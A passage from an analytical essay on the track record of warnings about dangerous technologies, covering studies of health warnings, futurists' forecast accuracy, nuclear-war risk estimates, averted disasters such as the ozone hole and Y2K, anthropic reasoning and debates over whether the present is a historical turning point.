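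The sample also leaves out warnings that everybody ignored, because Lawless collected controversies and those warnings never became controversial. A reviewer for the library journal *Choice* noted that nobody had made a comparable study of warnings that went unheeded and later proved true. If there were many of these, 58 percent is too low for health warnings in general, though it may be too high if people also ignored many false warnings.

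### Eighty-eight alleged false alarms

Critics of the precautionary principle, the policy of restricting a possible hazard before anyone has proved harm, say that it leads governments to regulate imaginary risks. Hansen, Krayer von Krauss and Tickner (2007), in *Categorizing Mistaken False Positives in Regulation of Human and Environmental Health*, searched the literature and interviewed experts for alleged examples. They found 88 and judged only four to be genuine.

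A case counted as a false positive only if regulators had acted against a suspected risk and later evidence gave "high confidence", meaning at least 67 percent, that the activity did not pose it. Hansen and Tickner's later account of the same study, *The precautionary principle and false alarms*, explains how the other 84 cases were classified.

| Category | Example |
|---|---|
| Real risk (about a third of the cases) | Acid rain, which damaged mountain spruce forests in the eastern United States |
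| "The jury is still out" (about a third) | Mobile phones and brain tumours |
| Alarm that led to no regulation | The measles, mumps and rubella (MMR) vaccine and autism |
| Too narrow a definition of risk | Nuclear power, where critics of the alarm left out radioactive waste |
| Trade-off between two risks | Nitrites in bacon, which can form carcinogens but prevent botulism |
| False positive (four cases) | Saccharin, which causes bladder cancer in rats but apparently not in people |

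The other three accepted cases were the restrictions on irradiating food, an American decision in 1971 to plant extra corn because of a blight that ended up doing little damage, and the swine flu vaccination campaign of 1976. President Gerald Ford decided to vaccinate the whole country after twelve soldiers fell ill at a base in New Jersey and one died. The epidemic never came. About 40 million people had received the vaccine when the campaign ended, and some of them died or became seriously ill because of it.

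Cox (2007), in *Regulatory False Positives*, welcomed the idea of such a count but thought the researchers' criteria made false alarms nearly impossible to find. He objected that they had called risks real when nobody had demonstrated any harm. In some cases, he said, they had treated deliberately cautious regulatory assumptions as measurements, or statistical associations as proven causes. In another, they had counted a risk as real just because a company had contaminated its own product. He argued that such criteria could classify even a nonexistent risk as real.

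Hansen and Tickner reply that any such grading is partly subjective, that they published their reasons so that others could repeat it, and that a different grader would agree on most of the 88 cases. That is plausible for acid rain, but Cox's argument about the total is stronger. The claim that the MMR vaccine causes autism is one of the clearest false alarms, and it was left off the list only because no government stopped using the vaccine. The share of false alarms is 5 percent if only the four accepted cases count, and about two thirds if everything outside the "real risk" category counts. Cox would also reclassify some of the real risks as false alarms.

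Most of the 88 cases came from a few books, several of them by critics who had set out to show that regulators overreact. Even an agreed figure would therefore measure how often those critics were right, rather than how often warnings in general are wrong. Hansen and Tickner also conclude that false alarms are rare compared with real dangers that people ignored, but their examples of ignored dangers came from case studies that the European Environment Agency had chosen because the dangers were ignored.

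### Grading the futurists

Several people have graded general forecasts about technology and reached opposite conclusions. Karnofsky's *The Track Record of Futurists Seems ... Fine* (2022) examined whether anyone can say much about the distant future. He had a stake in the answer because he argues that AI could make this the most important century in history. At his request, the consultancy Arb Research searched about a third of the non-fiction of Isaac Asimov, Arthur C. Clarke and Robert Heinlein for predictions about technology at least 30 years ahead. He picked these writers because people often call them the "Big Three" of science fiction. They were famous for their stories, so he had not selected them for being right.

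| | All forecasts | Forecasts of what technology could do | Difficult forecasts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Asimov | 44% of 52 | 73% of 15 | 48% of 21 |
| Clarke | 47% of 277 | 51% of 167 | 58% of 24 |
| Heinlein | 32% of 60 | 41% of 34 | 6% of 17 |

In 1964 Asimov correctly predicted that by 2014 people would read documents on their phone screens and that only unmanned craft would have landed on Mars. He wrongly expected cars to hover a foot or two off the ground. Heinlein's better forecasts included the prediction that humanity would not go extinct.

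The percentages leave out ambiguous cases and near misses. If those count as wrong, Asimov falls to 35 percent and Clarke to 40. Karnofsky called the overall record mediocre but far from hopeless. He found similar results for a 1967 book about the year 2000 by the nuclear strategist Herman Kahn and Anthony Wiener, which got about 45 percent of its forecasts right. Luke Muehlhauser thought that Kahn and Wiener had been 90 to 95 percent confident, which would make them badly overconfident. Karnofsky agreed that past forecasters were overconfident, but he distinguished that from having nothing useful to say.

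A few months later the programmer Dan Luu graded people on Wikipedia's list of well-known futurists. Many of their predictions were too vague or too distant to score. Counting only the predictions Luu could score, the inventor Ray Kurzweil got 7 percent right, the physicist Michio Kaku 3 percent and the business speaker Patrick Dixon 10 percent. Luu found that the futurists typically applied one big idea, such as exponential growth, to subjects they barely understood, and did not study their own mistakes. The software engineer Steve Yegge, who wrote about his own field, got about half of his predictions right. But Luu picked Yegge from memory as someone with a good record, so this comparison is weaker evidence than the futurists' scores.

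Luu also looked briefly at some famous pessimists and thought they did no better than the optimists. Paul Ehrlich predicted mass famines in the 1970s, and when they did not come, he changed the opening of his book to say "1970s and 1980s".

Karnofsky and Luu disagree partly because they graded different people, but they also interpret the same data differently. Volunteers had rated Kurzweil's 1999 predictions about 2019 on a five-point scale from true to false. Karnofsky counted "weakly true" as true and "weakly false" as false, and found nearly three wrong predictions for every right one. Luu objected that any prediction that isn't simply true is false as written. *Dan Luu on futurist predictions*, a reply to Luu, recalculated the results after removing the least complete sets of ratings. Of 105 predictions, 3 count as true if the average rating must round to "true", 6 if the median rating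 must be "true", and 14 if "true" only has to be the most common rating.

The reply also points out that someone who predicts an unlikely event for 2010 is technically wrong if it happens in 2011, but wrong in a very different way from someone whose event never happens. A failed urgency claim differs from a failed transformation claim in the same way. *Futurism's Track Record* reports the impression of someone who had tracked down many old predictions that futurists were much better than educated opinion at judging what would become possible, but often expected it too early and showed little ability to foresee its effects on society. If that is right, people who make turning-point claims should do best on transformation and worse on urgency and peril.

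The evidence here is thin. In 2019 Muehlhauser, working for the funder now called Coefficient Giving, looked for systematic evaluations of long-range forecasts and found only a few, all with serious limitations. For example, forecasters rarely stated how confident they were, and many worded their forecasts too vaguely to grade.

### Why none of these is the rate people want

For AI, the relevant question is how often claims that a technology threatens civilization have been right. Mazur's 58 percent, Karnofsky's 45 percent and Luu's 7 percent all measure something else.

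The warnings Mazur studied were about ordinary hazards. Many chemicals are poisonous at some dose, so a researcher who suspects one has a fair chance of being right, and doctors can check by counting the people who fall ill. Very few technologies, if any, can end a civilization, and nobody can check a warning about one by counting the civilizations that used it. The futurists mostly predicted gadgets, and someone who is good at predicting what engineers can build may not know what will destroy a society.

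The samples were also chosen in incompatible ways, so averaging the results would be meaningless. Lawless looked for controversies, Hansen and his colleagues for alleged mistakes, Karnofsky for famous novelists, and Luu for famous futurists.

### A tally of twelve turning-point claims

This small tally covers twelve turning-point claims from the histories of air power, nuclear weapons, automation, genetic engineering and nanotechnology. It is only an illustration, because the claims are well-known ones and not a random sample. It also leaves out very recent claims, such as the 2024 warning about mirror bacteria.

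The table scores the peril claim in each of the twelve cases by three rules. Strict scoring counts a claim as right only if the catastrophe happened. Middle scoring also counts a claim as right if people demonstrably averted the catastrophe, though none of the twelve qualifies this way, and it leaves out undecided claims. Generous scoring counts a claim as right if the technology exists and could plausibly do the damage.

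| Claim | Strict | Middle | Generous |
|---|---|---|---|
| Baldwin on bombers, 1932 | Wrong | Wrong | Wrong |
| Emergency Committee on nuclear war, 1946–47 | Wrong | Left out | Right |
| Russell on nuclear war, 1951 | Wrong | Left out | Right |
| Russell and Einstein on the hydrogen bomb, 1955 | Wrong | Left out | Right |
| Szilard on nuclear war, 1962 | Wrong | Left out | Right |
| *The Triple Revolution* on automation, 1964 | Wrong | Wrong | Wrong |
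| Chargaff on recombinant DNA, 1976 | Wrong | Wrong | Wrong |
| Schell on nuclear war, 1982 | Wrong | Left out | Right |
| Drexler on assemblers, 1986 | Wrong | Left out | Wrong |
| Kass on human cloning, 1997 | Wrong | Left out | Wrong |
| Joy on nanotechnology, 2000 | Wrong | Left out | Wrong |
| Center for Responsible Nanotechnology, 2003–08 | Wrong | Left out | Wrong |

The rate for each column is (successes + 1) / (cases + 2), following Laplace's rule. Five of the claims are about nuclear weapons, so the next table also shows the rates with each technology counted only once.

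| | Strict | Middle | Generous |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claims that were right | 0 of 12 | 0 of 3 | 5 of 12 |
| Rate by Laplace's rule | 7% | 20% | 43% |
| Technologies for which the claim was right | 0 of 6 | 0 of 3 | 1 of 6 |
| Rate by Laplace's rule | 13% | 20% | 25% |

The success rate for claims varies by a factor of six across the columns, although every column covers the same history. All five successes under generous scoring are claims about nuclear weapons, so the rate under that scoring falls from 43 to 25 percent when each technology counts once.

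None of these percentages is a usable estimate for AI. Laplace's rule starts from 50 percent when there are no cases, and a dozen failures lower it only to 7 percent. Reaching 1 percent would take 98 failures in a row. The middle rate is higher than the strict one only because it rests on three cases, which are compatible with a true rate anywhere from under 1 percent to about 60 percent. The half-and-half version of the rule that Freitas-Groff used would cut the strict rate from 7 percent to just under 4. This record therefore can't prove or refute the sceptical view that the true rate is near zero.

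Small changes to the list also affect the result. According to Harper, many people in the 1920s dreaded another world war. Counting that fear as a claim about modern weapons would add one clear success and nearly double the strict rate, to 13 percent. Bailey notes that Bertrand Russell told *Playboy* in 1963 that the odds were "about three to one against survival" to the end of the century. Adding his prediction as a new case would count against the nuclear warnings a second time because of one man's pessimism.

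The other parts of the twelve claims, transformation and urgency, have very different records. Half of the transformation claims were borne out (Baldwin's and the five about nuclear weapons), which gives 50 percent by Laplace's rule. None of the urgency claims was fully borne out, and only Baldwin's was partly borne out. This fits the impression that futurists are better at predicting what is possible than when it will happen, but the twelve cases are too few and too closely related to confirm it.

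### What a proper dataset would record

For a better count, researchers could read every issue of certain newspapers and magazines from chosen years and take every claim that fits the definition, whatever its outcome. For each one they would record:

- the exact words, including any condition, deadline or probability
- the transformation, peril and urgency claims, graded separately
- whether the person worked on the technology, and how many colleagues agreed
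- how well the argument stood up to what people knew at the time, as judged by someone who does not know the outcome
- the remedy the person wanted, and what governments and companies actually did
- any ties to other claims, such as a shared author, committee or theory
- the grades from at least two people working independently, and where they differed

marcel2 particularly wanted to know whether the people giving a warning were also building the technology, and whether their claims would have survived "an ounce of contemporary scrutiny". The second question is harder to answer fairly, since few graders could forget that there was no nuclear war in the 1960s. They might at least judge arguments about obscure technologies with the names and dates removed.

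The dataset would also have to include technologies that nobody warned about, so that researchers could calculate a likelihood ratio as well as a success rate.

Language models can now do much of this work with little human effort. Arb's study of the three novelists took about eight weeks. For *Automating Arb's Big Three Report*, in early 2025, Spicer gave one of Asimov's articles to a language model, which found 10 of the 14 predictions that human readers had found and gave 7 of those 10 the same score. Models have improved a great deal since, but people still have to decide which texts to search and what counts as a catastrophe.

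The limit that is hardest to overcome is the small number of independent cases. Distinguishing a true success rate of 5 percent from one of 10 percent with reasonable confidence would take roughly 150 independent claims. A thorough search might well find that many claims about civilization, but they would cover perhaps one or two dozen technologies, and most of the people who made them had read one another's work.

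## What survival and prevented disasters can show

None of the twelve catastrophes in that tally has happened, but this does not show that the dangers were imaginary. A real danger can pass without a disaster if the yearly risk is small or if people act in time. Extinction is a special case, because nobody would be left to notice that the warning had been right.

### Eighty-one years without a nuclear war

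If the annual risk of nuclear war has stayed the same since 1945, the chance of 81 years without a nuclear war is (1 − annual risk)^81.

| Annual risk | Chance of 81 years without nuclear war | How strongly the quiet years favour a risk of 0.1% instead |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 92% | – |
| 1% | 44% | 2 to 1 |
| 2% | 19% | 5 to 1 |
| 5% | 1.6% | 59 to 1 |

The years without nuclear war refute the claim that one was nearly certain, but they are only weak evidence against an estimate of 1 percent a year. If the risk had stayed at the 20 percent a year that Szilard's remark in 1962 implied, the chance of reaching 2026 without a nuclear war would be about 1 in 1.6 million.

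Most modern estimates are low enough to be consistent with 81 years without nuclear war. 80,000 Hours' *Nuclear weapons* gives a typical range of 0.25 to 2.5 percent a year, which makes the chance of 81 such years 82 percent at the low end of the range and 13 percent at the high end. *Can Humanity Achieve a Century of Nuclear Peace?* (Williams, Karger and colleagues, 2024) cites a 2005 survey in which 79 security experts gave a median 20 percent chance of a nuclear attack within ten years. No attack came, but that estimate implied an 80 percent chance that none would.

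The public is gloomier. The share of American adults who thought a nuclear war within ten years was "very likely" or "fairly likely" rose from 34 percent in February 2022 to 67 percent two years later. If "likely" means at least an even chance, and every decade since 1945 had carried that risk, the chance of avoiding a nuclear war until now would be at most 0.4 percent.

In July 2026 the physicist David Gross put the current risk of nuclear war at around 2 percent a year and said that "the half-life of civilization is 34 years", according to the Lindau Nobel Laureate Meetings (2026). A yearly risk of 2 percent does add up to an even chance of war in about 34 years. He also thinks the risk has doubled since the end of the twentieth century, so the earlier decades without nuclear war provide little evidence about his figure. But 34 years is the half-life of civilization only if any nuclear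 war would end it, which nobody has established.

Years without a nuclear war should lower a person's estimate of the risk more if they were less sure of it to begin with. A commenter on *A nuclear war forecast is not a coin flip* imagines flipping a coin that is either fair or always lands heads. Each head makes it more likely that the coin always lands heads. Similarly, suppose that someone in 1945 thought the yearly risk of nuclear war was equally likely to be zero or 2 percent, an average of 1 percent. After 81 years without one, they should put only a 16 percent chance on the risk being 2 percent, which lowers the average to about 0.3 percent. Someone who had been certain that the risk was exactly 1 percent would have no reason to change their estimate.

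The blogger Dynomight (2024) works through a less extreme case in *Datasets that change the odds you exist*, starting just after the Cuban missile crisis with an estimated 1 percent risk of nuclear war each year. After 62 years without one, a person who had been very confident in that estimate should lower it only to 0.99 percent, while a person who had thought the risk might be anything from 0 to 5 percent should lower it to 0.64 percent. Dynomight prefers the second starting point because the politics are too complicated for anyone to be sure of 1 percent. That seems right, so the years without a war justify lowering the estimate modestly.

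### When a warning prevents the disaster

A failed forecast has to pass a test of three questions to earn the grade "averted":

- Had researchers established how the harm would come about?
- Did people act before most of the harm arrived?
- Did those who did less suffer more?

The comparison with those who did less is the most useful part of the test, for the same reason that a drug trial needs patients who don't take the drug, but it is also the hardest to get. The precautions agreed at Asilomar fail an earlier part of the test, because experiments found no plausible way for ordinary altered bacteria to start an epidemic.

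The ozone layer is the strongest example for people who defend past warnings. In 1974 the chemists Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland worked out that chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), the gases in spray cans and refrigerators, would drift unchanged into the stratosphere, where ultraviolet light would break them up and release chlorine. Each chlorine atom could then destroy many thousands of molecules of ozone, which shields living things from ultraviolet light. Rowland reportedly told his wife that the work was going well but might mean the end of the world.

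In 1985 British scientists reported that the ozone over their Antarctic station had thinned by about a third in spring. In 1987 research aircraft flew into the hole and found that ozone fell sharply where chlorine monoxide, a product of the reaction suspected of destroying it, rose. Governments signed the Montreal Protocol that September, before the flights had finished. The treaty at first required rich countries to halve their use of CFCs, and later amendments ended production almost everywhere. Researchers knew the basic mechanism beforehand, and governments acted after the damage had begun but before most of it could occur.

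Countries share one atmosphere, so a country that kept making CFCs would not have lost more ozone than its neighbours. The treaty's effect therefore has to be judged by comparing periods or by simulating a world without it. When factories in eastern China secretly made one of the banned gases after 2012, the gas's decline in the atmosphere slowed. The decline sped up again after the government cracked down. In 2009 Paul Newman of NASA and his colleagues simulated a world without the treaty and found that two thirds of the ozone layer would be gone by 2065. In the real world, the layer should recover over most of the planet by about 2040, according to a UN assessment.

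The ozone warning therefore passes and should be graded "averted". It is less clear whether it was a turning-point claim, because people would probably have stopped making CFCs once the damage became obvious, though the gases stay in the air for fifty to a hundred years. If the warning counted as one, the tally's success rate under middle scoring would rise from 20 to 33 percent.

In a passage of *Memetic Judo #1*, Will Petillo argues that when many of the relevant experts have supported a prediction of doom, the threat has usually been real and people have acted to prevent it. He lists four cases from memory, and calls the ozone hole and nuclear war averted and climate change "mostly averted". Only the ozone hole is clearly a case of successful prevention. We can't know whether the Cold War would have led to nuclear war without efforts to prevent it, and the climate is still warming.

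The Y2K bug is a harder case. Programmers had stored years as two digits to save memory, so many computers would read 2000 as 1900. The fault was already causing failures by 1997, when a grocer in Michigan sued the supplier of its cash registers because they crashed whenever a customer's credit card expired in 2000. Companies and governments spent perhaps $300 billion or more on repairs before the deadline. Very little went wrong, though a hospital computer in Sheffield miscalculated the risk of Down's syndrome for more than 150 pregnant women.

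Italy, Russia and South Korea had started late and spent much less, and they had few serious failures either. The economist John Quiggin and others concluded that much of the money had been wasted. Defenders of the repairs reply that these countries depended less on old computers and received corrected software from the same American companies that everyone else used. If so, the heavier spending elsewhere partly protected them.

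Both sides have a point, because they are defending different claims. Repairs probably prevented ordinary failures, since the banks and payroll offices that found faults in testing would have had trouble without them. The most alarmed writers wrongly predicted that power, banking and transport would collapse together. Nobody had shown that this would happen, and if it had been likely, at least one of the late starters should have suffered a national breakdown.

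### Predictions nobody could record

If a prediction of human extinction came true, nobody would be left to read it. Any surviving list of such predictions must therefore consist entirely of failures, however dangerous the world is. This is an example of observation selection, the bias that arises because some outcomes leave nobody to record them.

Ćirković, Sandberg and Bostrom (2010), in *Anthropic Shadow*, argued that the same bias makes people underestimate natural dangers such as asteroids and giant volcanic eruptions. In their example, an eruption has a 50 percent chance of happening in a given period, and humanity has a 10 percent chance of surviving it. Out of 1,000 planets in that position, 500 have no eruption, and people survive on 50 of the 500 that do. Only 50 of the 550 planets with survivors, or 9 percent, have had an eruption, so survivors who judged the risk by that share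 would underestimate it by a factor of 5.5.

The gap is larger for deadlier events. If an eruption always killed everyone, nobody would be left to find evidence of one. The paper's title refers to the part of history that nobody could observe, and the paper concludes that people should have "no confidence" in estimates from the historical record for events certain to cause extinction.

Thomas (2024) replied in *Dispelling the Anthropic Shadow* that survival is itself evidence that deadly events are rare. Suppose that eruptions occur in half of all periods on 1,000 violent planets, and in one period out of eleven on 1,000 quieter planets. Each eruption has a 90 percent chance of ending all life on its planet. After eleven periods, about 391 of the quieter planets would still have life, compared with only one or two of the violent ones.

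The survivors on violent planets would typically find one eruption in eleven periods, a record that would badly mislead them, but there are very few such survivors. On average, about 39 quieter planets and 0.5 violent planets would have inhabitants who could look back on exactly one eruption. Someone who finds one eruption in eleven periods should therefore favour the lower rate by about 72 to 1, so the record is a good guide in this case.

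Thomas also imagines a Martian who studies the Earth's history from a safe distance. The Martian could have found a dead Earth and a human could not, but both know the same facts about eruptions, so he thinks they should reach the same estimate. People who accept the self-sampling assumption, a rule for reasoning from one's own existence, may not agree. Dynomight reaches the same conclusion as Thomas using the example of Russian roulette. If players fired into the ground and went home when the gun went off, they would learn exactly as much about the gun from a click as they would if they fired at themselves.

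In 1983 Piet Hut and Martin Rees argued that particle colliders were safe because cosmic rays had caused more energetic collisions on the Earth and Moon for 4.5 billion years without disaster. Ćirković and colleagues thought this record was not reassuring, since people could only find themselves on a planet that had survived. Max Tegmark and Bostrom had already found a way around this problem in 2005. If such disasters were common, most observers would live on planets that formed early, but the Earth formed fairly late. From this they estimated that the chance of such a disaster is below one in a billion per year.

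Thomas's argument seems stronger. It implies that the years humanity has survived are evidence about the danger of extinction, but that counting the failed prophecies from those years adds nothing. If two hundred prophets said the world would end in the twentieth century, the single fact that it survived the century refuted them all.

### Catastrophes that leave survivors

Observation selection can't explain why most of the warnings failed. If bombing had reduced Europe to anarchy in 1940, many people would still have lived to remember Baldwin's speech. The same is true of mass unemployment, most epidemics and probably nuclear war.

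The paper *We've been fine before, so we'll be fine again is a fallacy* uses a simulation of 100,000 worlds to test how far survivors underestimate the risk of disasters. Disasters of every size, from those killing 2 percent of people to those killing everyone, were equally likely. The average inhabitant estimated the risks from their own world's history. Except for extinction, the bias was "surprisingly small", because populations usually recovered. When disasters also did lasting damage to growth, people underestimated the risk of the worst survivable ones by about half. The paper says the real bias is probably larger, but also that an all-out nuclear war would probably leave about 30 percent of people alive.

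*Nuclear Fine-Tuning* argues that the bias extends to any catastrophe that would greatly reduce the population, since fewer people would be alive to look back on it. Suppose half of all worlds had a nuclear war that permanently cut their population by 70 percent. About 23 percent of people would then live in a world that had fought one. Even if Thomas is wrong and this calls for a correction, people would underestimate the risk by only a factor of about two.

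Survivorship is also a poor explanation of why the Cold War never became a nuclear war. *Anthropics doesn't explain why the Cold War stayed Cold* points out that anyone who uses this explanation has to explain why the two world wars happened. One commenter adds that a Martian historian who asked how humans avoided blowing themselves up would want to hear about causes such as deterrence or luck.

### Bostrom's urn

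In *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019), Nick Bostrom, a philosopher who helped describe the anthropic shadow, compares invention to drawing balls from an urn. People can't put a ball back because they can't un-invent a technology. White balls are beneficial technologies, grey balls are mixed, and a black ball is a technology that by default destroys the civilization that invents it. Nobody has drawn a black ball yet, which Bostrom attributes to luck rather than caution.

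Bostrom's main example of a "black ball", a technology that by default devastates the civilization that invents it, is a nuclear bomb that anyone could make from glass, metal and a source of electricity. A real bomb needs uranium or plutonium that is very hard to produce, but physicists could not have been sure of that before they did the research. Bostrom counts the death of 15 percent of the world's people as devastation, so most black balls would leave survivors, and their absence from history is therefore evidence that they are rare.

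Survival so far is evidence mainly against high estimates of how many inventions are "black balls", meaning technologies that destroy civilization by default. Freitas-Groff's longest list of frightening inventions has about 80 entries. If 1 in 20 such inventions were black balls, the chance of having none among 80 would be under 2 percent. If 1 in 100 were, the chance would be 45 percent, and the next 80 would be slightly more likely than not to include one.

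These figures also assume that the technologies invented so far were as likely to be catastrophic as those still to come. Inventors tend to reach simple technologies before powerful ones, so the most dangerous may come later, in which case a long record of survival is weak evidence about them. Better defences, such as faster vaccines, may also come later. And a technology can seem survivable for a long time before it causes a catastrophe. Nuclear weapons, first built in 1945, could still cause the war that people feared.

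People do not always draw blind, however. With mirror bacteria, scientists described the ball before anyone could draw it.

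## How improbable it is to live at a turning point

Some sceptics make an argument that does not depend on how past warnings turned out. They say that human history is so long, and a lifetime so short, that it would be an extraordinary coincidence for the decisive moment to fall within our own lifetimes. William MacAskill has made the most careful version of this argument, against Parfit's idea that people now live at the hinge of history. Others have applied simpler versions to AI.

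### MacAskill's "influentialness"

MacAskill asked whether people who want to do good should spend their money now or invest it for their successors to spend. The choice could matter a great deal, because money that earns 5 percent a year after inflation grows about 17,000-fold in two hundred years. Spending now makes sense only if the present offers unusually good opportunities. MacAskill therefore defines the influentialness of a time as the expected good a person can do then by spending a unit of resources directly rather than investing it.

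By this definition, influence requires knowledge as well as opportunity. A hunter-gatherer who could have changed the whole human future but had no way of knowing it lived at a pivotal time, but not an influential one. A generation that faced a disaster it could not prevent would also have little influence. So the transformation and peril claims about a technology could both be true even if people today are not especially influential. MacAskill's arguments instead cast doubt on the idea that people can and must decide the outcome now.

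He tests the hypothesis that people alive today are among the most influential of an astronomical number of people who will ever live. He suggests that "among the most influential" could mean in the top million.

### One in a million trillion

He starts from the self-sampling assumption, a rule that Nick Bostrom named. Under this rule, before people consider any evidence about their own position, they should reason as if they were a random draw from everyone who ever lives. Scotland has 5.4 million people, so a Scot who knew nothing about their own sense of humour should put their chance of being one of the country's hundred funniest people at 100 in 5.4 million.

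If people settled a thousandth of the Milky Way's about 100 billion stars as densely as the Earth, a trillion trillion people would be yet to live. The chance that a random one of them is among the million most influential is one in a million trillion, roughly the chance of dealing three royal flushes in a row. If only a hundred trillion people are yet to live, the chance is still one in 100 million.

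A claim with a tiny prior probability can still be believable, given enough evidence. Any particular order of a shuffled pack has a probability of about 1 in 10^68, yet people who deal the cards believe the order they see. But if the cards came out in perfect order, suit by suit, the dealer would suspect that nobody had shuffled them. MacAskill thinks the hinge claim is suspicious in the same way, because bad reasoning could easily produce it. People notice the events around them more than those of the past or future, and campaigners have a motive to think their cause is urgent.

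His example is Li Si, who urged the ruler of the Chinese state of Qin to conquer its rivals because this was "the one moment in 10,000 ages". Li Si is an awkward choice because he was largely right. Qin defeated its last rival in 221 BC, and although the dynasty soon fell, emperors ruled China for most of the next two thousand years.

Strong evidence could still overcome a low prior. A medical trial that barely reaches statistical significance has a likelihood ratio of about 3, and some statisticians call a ratio of 100 decisive. Raising a probability from 1 in 100 million to 1 in 10 would take a ratio of more than 10 million, and MacAskill doubts that informal arguments about future technology can provide evidence that strong.

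*Are we living at the most influential time in history?* (MacAskill, 2019), an earlier version of his argument, estimates how far apparent signs of a turning point should raise the probability that we are living at one. Suppose people in the most influential century would certainly see such signs, and people in 1 percent of other centuries would see equally convincing ones. The likelihood ratio is then 100, which would raise a prior of 1 in 100,000 to only about 1 in 1,000. He thinks 1 percent is a low guess, since the Reformation and both world wars could have looked like the most influential time to people living through them. The record of past turning-point claims can help estimate this percentage. If it were 10 percent, the ratio would be only 10.

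### Mogensen's correction

In *The hinge of history hypothesis* (2022), the philosopher Mogensen objects that MacAskill tested the wrong claim. Parfit thought the present was decisive because humanity might not survive it. MacAskill's hypothesis assumes that humanity survives and goes on to settle the stars, so anyone who knew it was true would have no reason to worry about extinction. Mogensen suggests assuming only that the expected number of future people is astronomical, which allows a real chance that there will be hardly any.

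This changes the arithmetic. Let N be the number of people alive now or in the future, in millions. If N were known to equal n, the chance of being in the top million would be 1/n. Since nobody knows N, each possibility has to count in proportion to its probability:

P(top million) = Σ (1/n) × P(N = n) = E(1/N)

Here E stands for the expectation, or probability-weighted average. Dividing 1 by the average size of the future, written 1/E(N), gives a different answer.

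Suppose, for example, that civilization has a 1 percent chance of ending in each century, and that every century it lasts is equally likely to be the most influential. The present century then has about a 4.7 percent chance of being the most influential. Dividing 1 by the average duration, a hundred centuries, gives only 1 percent. That figure is too low because it ignores the possibility that civilization ends early, which would leave few other centuries that could be the most influential.

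The gap is enormous if humanity might one day spread to the stars. If there is a 10 percent chance that the current generation of 7.7 billion people (7,700 million) is the last, E(1/N) is at least 0.1 × 1/7,700, or 1 in 77,000. That is at least ten trillion times higher than one in a million trillion.

MacAskill partly answered Mogensen's correction in a note he added to *Are we living at the most influential time in history?* in 2020. He said he was really interested in the joint claim that this century is the most influential and that an enormous future follows it. The correction barely raises the probability of that joint claim. It raises the probability that this century is the most influential through futures in which humanity soon dies out, where people today rank high mainly because so few come after them.

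But whether the future is long may depend on what people do now. If a preventable disaster killed everyone this century, the century would seem decisive even though no long future followed. Toby Ord made a similar objection in the comments on the 2019 post, arguing that MacAskill's method proved too much because it would imply, before anyone had examined a single danger, that extinction this century was almost impossible. This seems right, since someone who thinks there is a 10 percent chance of extinction this century must also think there is at least a 10 percent chance that no later century will matter more.

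Ord prefers a prior that gives more weight to early times, because some events can happen only once. After humanity dies out, or one group fixes its values permanently, no later century can be decisive. He applied Laplace's rule to the roughly 2,000 centuries of human existence and estimated a chance of about 1 in 2,000 that such an event will happen in the next century. When he counted people instead of centuries, the chance rose to 5 percent, because about a twentieth of everyone who has ever lived is alive now.

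MacAskill replied that the same rule would have given the first human being a 50 percent chance of being the strongest person ever. Ord said he would not use the rule for such cases, but he conceded that, counted in centuries, it would have given humanity only a 1 in 2,001 chance of getting this far without a decisive event. His 5 percent is therefore not reliable either, but two reasonable people reached estimates that differ by a factor of more than a trillion before considering any evidence about technology.

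### Whether later people will have more influence

MacAskill's other argument is based on the growth of knowledge rather than on priors. An educated European in 1600 believed that witches could summon storms and that straw produced mice, accepted slavery as natural, and knew nothing of asteroid impacts. Such a person would have done more good by leaving money to people today than by trying to improve the distant future directly. People today also know more than people did in 1920 or 1970. If knowledge keeps growing, later generations should be more influential still.

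Mogensen finds it surprising that influence could increase over time, since earlier people can affect later ones but later people can't affect earlier ones. Influence can increase only because its definition leaves out investment, and he cannot tell where investment ends and direct spending begins. MacAskill counts time spent recruiting altruists as investment, but seems to count efforts to change a society's values as direct spending. If investment means any spending for the sake of the distant future, it covers nearly everything that the people who care most about that future would want to do.

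Mogensen also thinks MacAskill makes the wrong comparison. A donor has to compare spending with investing at the same moment. Suppose both had always done equal good and had become more effective over the centuries. Direct influence would have risen the whole time, yet donors would have no reason to wait. MacAskill also mostly compares the present with the past, instead of showing that influence rose steadily from one past century to the next. His evidence that the present is more influential than any earlier time is also evidence that the present is special.

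The researcher Carl Shulman, commenting on the 2019 post, doubted that influence had risen at all. He thought 1960 might have been a much better time than the present for one more person to start work on the risks from dangerous machines. The founders of computer science were already discussing such machines, and the first people to work on a neglected problem usually achieve more than those who join later.

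Given these objections, MacAskill's argument is a weak reason to doubt warnings about a technology. It might persuade a donor to save money for later, but the savings would be useless if the predicted catastrophe came before anyone could spend them.

### Counting years, people or growth

The essayist deBoer, in *The Temporal Copernican Principle*, makes the argument without referring to the galaxy. Copernicus showed that the Earth has no special place in the cosmos, and deBoer thinks people should likewise assume that they have no special place in time. He supposes that humanity will last 300,000 years in total, including 50,000 still to come, and that a long human life lasts 100 years. He says that such a life covers 0.33 percent of the total, though the correct figure is 0.033 percent. He wants extraordinary evidence before believing that the most important period falls within one lifetime,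 particularly since everyone is inclined to overrate their own time.

*The Rage of the AI Guy*, a later essay by deBoer about AI enthusiasts, calls the expectation that tomorrow will be more or less like today "easily the best bet that any human being can ever make". It is a good bet, but people would also have won it on almost every day before a catastrophe. One reader of deBoer's first essay compared its reasoning to quoting the low odds of a plane crash after a wing has come off, where the lost wing stood for the invention of nuclear weapons.

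Alexander (2024), in *Contra DeBoer On Temporal Copernicanism*, replies that the answer depends on what such events are spread over. His example of a recent life is deBoer's, about four decades so far.

| Events fall evenly across | Chance for one lifetime | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Years | 0.03% | The largest asteroid strike in human history |
| People | 7% | The life of the greatest playwright |
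| Economic and technical progress | About 15% | The most important invention so far |

The 7 percent is the share of all people ever born who are alive today. To measure progress, Alexander starts with the world economy, which has grown from about $40 trillion to $120 trillion a year in deBoer's lifetime. In dollars, that is two thirds of all growth ever. But a new tractor that raises a harvest from 10,000 bushels to 10,100 matters less than the invention of farming, which might have raised it from 10 to 100. He therefore uses logarithms, which count every doubling equally, and this puts the share at 20 percent. A rough estimate from productivity figures gives 15 percent, and he settles on that.

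He then estimates the chance of a singularity, which he defines, following Robin Hanson, as a change as large as the agricultural or industrial revolution. There have been two such changes, so he doubles the 15 percent to get about a 30 percent chance in a lifetime.

Alexander is less sure about an apocalypse. If the world ended tomorrow, 7 percent of all the people who ever lived would have been right to expect the end in their lifetimes, so he argues that nobody should find that expectation absurd. But he admits that this figure measures how surprised people should be if the world ended, not how likely that is, and he doesn't know how to calculate the likelihood.

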